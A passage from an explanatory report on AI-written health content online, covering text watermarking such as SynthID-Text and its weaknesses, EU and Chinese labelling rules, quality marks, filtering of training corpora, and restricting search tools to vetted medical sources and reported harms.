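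The researchers would also need to repeat each training run, because two models trained on the same text can differ by chance. They would need to test the models before and after tuning. They could reduce costs by giving extra training to an existing model instead of building each one from scratch, provided its original training text dated from before ChatGPT. The existing model would have to be large enough to answer some questions about rare diseases before the extra training.

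## Tests of labelling, detection and filtering

Researchers need to know which pages a language model wrote before they can measure how those pages affect later models, and developers need to know before they can leave them out. An AI company can mark text as its model generates it. After that, a publisher can label the page, a developer can filter it out of a training corpus, and a search tool can exclude it.

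### A pattern in the choice of words

A watermark is a statistical pattern in generated text that software can recognise later. Google adds one called SynthID-Text to the answers of its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The software uses a secret key and the four preceding tokens to give every possible next token a score of 0 or 1. In the simplest version, it then draws two candidates according to the model's usual probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks one at random if the scores are equal.

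Suppose the model is writing about the causes of tiredness, and the next word is "poor" with a probability of 50%, "broken" with 30% or "insufficient" with 20%. The software draws two candidates from these words and writes the one with the higher score. If "poor" scores 0 and the other two score 1, it writes "poor" only when both candidates are "poor", which happens 25% of the time, so the combined share of the other two words rises from 50% to 75%. If the previous four tokens were different, "poor" might score 1, so over many sentences each word keeps its usual frequency.

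Anyone with the key can recalculate the scores. In text without the watermark, about half of the tokens score 1. For a text of T tokens, this formula gives the distance from half in standard deviations:

z = (number of 1s − T/2) / (√T / 2)

If 60% of the tokens in a 200-token text score 1, z is 2.8, and ordinary text would score that high less than 0.3% of the time. In a 50-token text, the same 60% gives a z of only 1.4, which ordinary text would reach about 10% of the time, so short passages are hard to identify. SynthID-Text gets more evidence from each token by running a knockout tournament, usually of 30 rounds, with new scores in every round. A 200-token text then has 6,000 scores, and z is 3.1 if just 52% of them are 1.

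The watermark also needs the model to have a real choice of words. For one round with two candidates, the expected share of 1s is:

1/2 + (1 − sum of the squared probabilities) / 4

This gives 65.5% for the sentence about tiredness. If the model is 98% sure of the next word, as it might be in a standard dosing instruction, the share is only 51%. Medical text with fixed wording will therefore carry a weaker watermark than chatty advice of the same length. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) reports a similar weakness in translation, where the original text limits word choice. An existing method that watermarks whole sentences performed poorly on translations even before anyone tried to remove the watermark.

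To test whether the watermark made answers worse, Google compared user feedback on about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. Thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test on 3,000 questions, people compared the answers side by side, and their ratings showed no significant difference in correctness or helpfulness. Neither test focused on medicine.

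### Paraphrase, translation and unmarked models

Each score depends on a token and the four before it, so changing one token disturbs five scores. An editor who replaced every tenth token would make half of the scores random. In the 200-token example, the share of 1s would fall from 60% to 55%, and z from 2.8 to 1.4.

Paraphrasing does more damage to watermarks. *VOW* (2026) tested several watermarks after replacing words with synonyms and after having language models paraphrase the text. None stayed reliably detectable after paraphrasing. The detector for VOW's own watermark detected fewer than 10% of the paraphrased texts. A clinic employee who asks a second chatbot to make a draft friendlier could remove the first chatbot's watermark without knowing it was there, although the second might add its own.

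Some researchers try to tie the watermark to a text's meaning, which a paraphrase should preserve. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) tested this approach on 200-token texts that another model had paraphrased or translated into German and French. The researchers set their detection threshold using unaltered English text. They caution that the false-alarm rate may differ for rewritten text, so a high detection rate in German would mean little without also measuring how often unmarked German text triggers the detector.

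Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that a watermark works only if the company running the model applies it, which is hard to enforce for open models because anyone can download and run them. Suppose 60% of AI-written health pages come from watermarked systems, and editing destroys the mark on half of those. A perfect watermark detector would then find 30% of the AI-written pages. The rest would have no mark, so developers can't assume that an unmarked page was written by a human.

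People can also forge watermarks. If a developer automatically deleted every watermarked page, someone could copy an accurate leaflet, add a fake watermark and get the copy deleted. A watermark is much better evidence when nobody has a reason to fake or remove it, as with a hospital's own note-writing software.

### Signed records and copied text

An AI company can also attach a record to a file to show that a model generated the content. The record has a digital signature that no longer matches if someone alters the record. This can work well for images, and for text in a format that can carry such a record.

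Signed metadata is information attached to a file, so it is lost when someone copies only the text, as when the clinic employee from the first section pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a website. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) acknowledges that free-form text "cannot transport metadata". It therefore asks for two kinds of marking on most content but only a watermark on free-form text.

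Companies that sign the code also agree to keep existing records, where feasible, when their AI systems transform a marked file. They must forbid users from intentionally stripping the records, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. But people routinely paste text into web pages, and most of them are not trying to hide anything.

Signed records may be more useful to careful publishers. A hospital could sign the leaflets its doctors have reviewed and include the review date, and a search tool could check the signature before using a leaflet. The hospital would have a reason to keep the record attached, whereas a supplement seller has little reason to keep a record that a chatbot wrote its page. A signature would only confirm who published the leaflet and when, so a search tool would also need a list of trusted publishers.

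### The European rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect it. Businesses and professionals who publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform people about matters of public interest must label it visibly. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists public health as one of these matters. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

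The AI Omnibus amendment extended the deadline for systems to start marking their output to 2 December 2026 if they were on the market before 2 August (law firm Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). The delay did not apply to visible labels.

Text that a person has properly reviewed needs no label if a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2026) adopted in July, the reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts. A spelling check or a review by another AI system does not count. The table applies the guidelines to health text.

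| Text | Does it need a visible label? |
|---|---|
| A lifestyle website's article on diets for a disease, partly rewritten by AI, with no expert review | Yes |
| The same article after a qualified person has checked the facts and the publisher has taken responsibility | No |
| An article that AI wrote and another AI reviewed, with a person checking only the grammar | Yes |
| An article that AI reworded after the editor had approved it | Yes |
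| A chatbot's answer that only the person who asked can see | No |
| A note in a hospital's internal records | No |

Under these rules, a label means that AI helped write the text and nobody qualified has checked it. Such a label is more useful to a patient than one applied to all AI-assisted text. A search tool could reasonably rank labelled health pages lower, because the lack of qualified review matters whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

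A missing label is harder to interpret. The page could be human-written, reviewed by an expert, or in breach of the rules. It could also be a health blog run purely as a hobby, which is exempt. Or it could be older than the rules. The Commission does not require labels on content from before 2 August 2026, so most of the AI-written pages in the August crawl will probably stay unlabelled. Text written earlier but published after that date does need a label, according to the law firm Peterka & Partners.

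The marking duty also has gaps. The guidelines treat AI translations as minor edits that need no mark, although AI summaries need one. A mistranslated dose could therefore enter a web crawl unmarked. The law firm Freshfields notes that the code requires watermarks only on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words. A clinic could build a long page of questions and answers with no watermark by asking a chatbot for 20 short answers, one at a time.

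It is also unclear who will be able to check the marks. The Commission's guidelines call for detection tools that any third party can use, ideally on their own device. But because watermarks in free-form text can be unreliable, the code lets companies restrict those detectors to verified expert users. Crawler operators would need to run every company's detector on billions of pages, so bulk access matters more to them than a website that checks one pasted paragraph at a time.

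*AI Watermarking* (2026), a study of American and European policy documents, found ambiguous and inconsistent definitions of content transparency and related terms. One example is the distinction between marking and labelling. An invisible watermark alone doesn't meet a publisher's duty to label a health article, and a developer's software may not recognise a visible label unless publishers word or format it in a standard way.

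### Signatures, but little evidence of compliance

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). They include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, whose systems probably produce a large share of AI-written health text. CADE also names publishers and other users of AI, including Lufthansa, Bulgari and Getty Images, but no health publisher.

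Signatories have promised to follow the code, but no one appears to have measured yet how many health pages comply. Disclosure was rare before the law. Russell and colleagues found it in seven of 200 newspaper articles that their detector had flagged, and Allaham and Diakopoulos found none on 200 flagged pages that AI search tools had cited. Repeating the second check on European health pages from 2027 would be an inexpensive first test of the law. The researchers would have to ask publishers about their review process, because a flagged page without a label may be legal.

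China's labelling rules, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies, took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on AI-generated text and hidden labels in file metadata. Online platforms must check for these labels and tell users whether a post is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being AI-generated. The last category lets platforms label text whose author removed the original label, but human writing may also be wrongly labelled if a detector flags it.

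*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) recommends that the disclosure policies of social media and search platforms cover AI content about symptoms and about the effectiveness and risks of treatments. It proposes a "three strikes" rule that would permanently ban creators who keep failing to disclose such content. It also asks platforms to be open about how accurate their detection tools are. These two recommendations should be adopted together, because a ban based on an unreliable detector could remove a careful doctor who writes in a second language.

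### Quality marks

A quality mark certifies how an organisation produces its health information, whether or not it uses AI. In the UK, the Patient Information Forum, a membership body for people who work in health information, runs one called the PIF TICK. Independent assessors decide which organisations may use the mark.

On 2 November 2026 the Patient Information Forum published an open letter from 115 health charities and other organisations, including Cancer Research UK and the British Heart Foundation. The signatories want the government to set up a scheme for verifying UK health sources that builds on marks such as the PIF TICK, and want AI systems in the UK to prioritise those sources (*Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information*). The forum's director, Sophie Randall, says AI answers often rely on American sources that may be irrelevant in the UK.

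Almost half of the forum's members who answered an earlier survey had seen errors about their own subject in Google's AI Overviews. This suggests that errors are widespread across subjects, but it doesn't measure how frequent they are, because the survey counts a member who saw one error in a hundred answers the same as one who saw errors daily. The forum also has an interest in the outcome because it runs the mark it wants the government to build on.

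A quality mark is relevant to patients because they need to know whether someone competent checked the page. But assessment takes time and effort, so a small charity for a rare disease may have excellent pages and no mark. Researchers could easily test whether search tools already favour certified pages by comparing how often they cite certified and uncertified pages on the same subject.

### Cleaning a training corpus

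Developers who want to avoid AI-written text can use old crawls, choose their sources or run a detector.

Using only crawls from before late 2022 is the most reliable way to exclude AI-written health content, though it also excludes everything doctors have learned since then. The crawl date is better evidence of a page's age than the date printed on the page, which the site's owner can change.

Choosing sources takes little work and allows newer text. Government sites have a much smaller share of AI-written pages than .com sites, but a corpus limited to .gov and .edu addresses would leave out the UK's National Health Service, most patient charities and many medical journals. A hand-picked list would be better than a rule based on addresses, though someone would have to maintain it.

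One sensible compromise would be to combine old crawls, for knowledge that changes slowly, with recent pages from a short list of medical publishers. This should preserve old descriptions of rare diseases while adding new treatment advice. The developer would still have to remove or mark advice that experts have since reversed. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on medical questions.

A detector can check pages from any source, but a filter based on one would miss some AI-written pages and remove some human-written ones. By a rough calculation using figures from Visokay and colleagues, 1,000 English-only pages from August 2026 would include about 328 AI-written pages and 672 human-written ones. If Open Pangram catches 72% of the AI-written pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of the human-written ones, the filter would remove 236 AI-written pages and 30 human-written ones. This would reduce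 the AI-written share from 32.8% to 12.5%. The true result would probably be worse, because detectors miss more AI-written text when it comes from a newer model or a person has edited it.

Filtering would wrongly remove some kinds of human-written pages more often than others. Open Pangram's false alarms were far more common on pages that mixed English with another language, and Dathathri and colleagues note that detectors of this kind may make more mistakes with non-native writers. A filter could therefore remove a hospital's bilingual leaflets from the corpus.

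Better detectors are expensive to run across the web. Pangram's commercial detector costs more than $1 per site, according to He and colleagues. If that price covers 15 pages, as in their method, running the detector on all 2.14 billion pages of the August crawl would cost over $140 million. If 1% of the pages were about health, checking only those would cost about $1.4 million, which a large developer could afford.

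Outsiders can seldom tell whether developers do any of this. Hugging Face published counts of typical ChatGPT phrases in FineWeb, but no comparable figures appear to be public for the corpora used to train the leading chatbots. EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the Commission. The summary could list the websites a developer used, but a separate measurement would be needed to show how many pages on those sites were written by a model.

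### Does origin predict accuracy?

All these filters select text by origin, but both people and models can write false pages. Suppose a collection has 250 AI-written pages, of which 20% contain a serious error, and 750 human-written pages, of which 10% do. A perfect filter for AI text would remove 50 bad pages and 200 good ones. The error rate would fall from 12.5% to 10%, and 75 bad human-written pages would remain. If both kinds of page had the same error rate, the filter would remove a quarter of the collection without improving its accuracy.

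In the newspaper check by Russell and colleagues, AI-generated articles contained invented claims far more often than human-written ones. In the retrieval experiment by Yu and colleagues, however, the AI-written pages gave the correct answer more often than the pages found through Google. Removing AI text would therefore have made the newspaper collection more accurate but the retrieval collection less accurate. The results probably differ because the model in the retrieval experiment had several existing sources to combine.

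Excluding every medical research paper with signs of AI editing would be unreasonable. It would leave a developer with about a tenth of the newest research and remove far more work from China and South Korea than from Britain.

Filtering out AI-written text could also deprive patients of useful information. DeVerna and colleagues point out that much authoritative health information online is written for doctors, and that AI systems can put it into plain language. If a hospital uses a chatbot to simplify a leaflet and has a nurse check it, the result may be the most useful page on the subject for someone who reads with difficulty.

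Developers have good reasons to record the origin of pages even when every page is accurate. If one chatbot wrote two hundred clinic pages, a model that treats them as independent opinions will be too confident in whatever they share. A developer who knew their origin could keep them but give them less weight, perhaps counting near-identical pages as one. The EU code requires only a record that the content is AI-generated or altered, with further details optional, so that record may not be enough to group pages by model. Comparing the pages' wording might work better.

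For accuracy, there is a stronger case for filtering by evidence of review than by AI origin, which can instead be a reason to look for that evidence. A page with a named medical reviewer, a recent review date and references that exist would pass whether a person or an AI drafted it. But these signs are easy to fake, as the site network with the invented author and AI-generated portrait shows, so someone would have to verify at least a sample.

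### Answering only from vetted sources

Search tools can choose between sources each time they answer a question. DeVerna and colleagues recommend that AI companies treat health questions as a separate, higher-risk category and answer them only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) makes a looser recommendation, that developers maintain trusted collections for critical subjects and use the open web only under explicit conditions on provenance and confidence. Neither recommendation was accompanied by a test.

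The experiment by Amirshahi and colleagues gives an idea of the largest possible gain. One helpful page raised three models' accuracy on general medical questions by about 5 to 27 percentage points. A single harmful page lowered accuracy by about 40 points, so avoiding harmful pages mattered more. Because the researchers supplied the page, these figures assume that the library always contains the right page and that the search always finds it.

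Real tools have performed less well. Xu and colleagues found that claims in AI Overviews were about as likely to lack support when they cited credible websites as when they cited less credible ones. General chatbots beat two products made for doctors in the NYU Langone comparison, and three research tools did worst in the test of retracted papers. None of these studies compared the same model with and without a restricted library, which would be necessary to test the proposal.

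A restricted library would also leave some questions unanswered. Suppose a tool limited to the library answers 700 of 1,000 questions and gets 95% of those right, while a tool that searches the whole web answers all 1,000 and gets 80% right. The restricted tool gives 35 wrong answers instead of 200, but only 665 right ones instead of 800. It would be the safer choice if the people with the other 300 questions asked a pharmacist or doctor, but perhaps not if they used a less careful chatbot.

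The unanswered questions would probably be about new supplements, very rare diseases and treatments that medical societies have not yet discussed. These are also the data voids in which planted claims did best, so refusing to answer would often be right. A tool could show a notice that its medical sources do not cover the subject and offer a web search with a clear warning. That would have helped with bixonimania, since no medical society had a page on it.

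A better ranker may offer some of the same protection without a fixed list. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the model-based ranker did so against fairly crude misleading pages. But even a good ranker can't return a sound page if none exists.

### Getting corrections into the index

Retractions are harder for search tools to detect than corrections to a web page, because the retraction notice is often a separate document. The original paper may remain in a preprint archive, on an author's website and in summaries on other sites, with no warning attached.

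A search tool could check each paper's identifier against a list of retractions, such as the Retraction Watch database, just before using the paper. This check would protect users even if the underlying model had learned a retracted paper's false result in training, as long as the tool also instructed the model not to rely on its memory of the paper. It would not catch a clinic's page that repeats the result without citing the paper.

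Medical guidelines need something similar. If a society replaces its advice on blood pressure, the old document may still be online at its own address even though it no longer applies. Publishers could add a machine-readable link from the old version to the new one, which search companies could follow automatically.

### Public reports and access for researchers

Even good controls on sources will miss some harmful answers, and few people outside the AI companies can currently find out about them. DeVerna and colleagues compare this with medicines, where doctors can report harm from a drug and regulators can notice a pattern that no single doctor would have seen. No such system exists for chatbots' health advice.

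They propose giving people a right to retrieve their own health conversations, which would have helped the doctors of the man who took sodium bromide. Companies would report harmful exchanges, including those they had flagged internally, and someone would collect and investigate the reports, as is done with reports of harm from drugs. Independent researchers would also get continuing access to the systems, in every language the systems serve, because a company that reports on itself also decides what counts as harm. The EU already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data, but DeVerna and colleagues say compliance has fallen well short of what the law requires.

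Another of their proposals is much harder to carry out. They want social media platforms to withhold AI-generated health content from wide distribution until experts have vetted it, but they also write that public health agencies can't feasibly check the millions of personalised messages AI systems might produce. Platforms could perhaps vet only the few posts about to reach a large audience, which would cover much of the exposure with far less work.

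They would also extend malpractice law to chatbots that give medical guidance, and remove any immunity American companies have for harmful AI-generated health content under Section 230, the law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. In May 2026 a court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims that AI Overviews had made about certain publishers, because it considered the overviews Google's own statements. The ruling is preliminary and concerned reputations, not health. If other courts adopt the same reasoning, a company could not escape responsibility for a dangerous answer by showing that it came from a clinic's web page.

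To be useful for tracing AI-written sources, reports of harm would need to include the conversation, the model version, the list of pages the tool retrieved and a saved copy of each page. The copies are needed because a publisher may quietly correct or delete the relevant paragraph within days. With them, an investigator could remove one page at a time, ask the question again and see which page had caused the error. The total number of health conversations would also matter, because a hundred reports from a thousand conversations call for a very different response than a hundred from a million.
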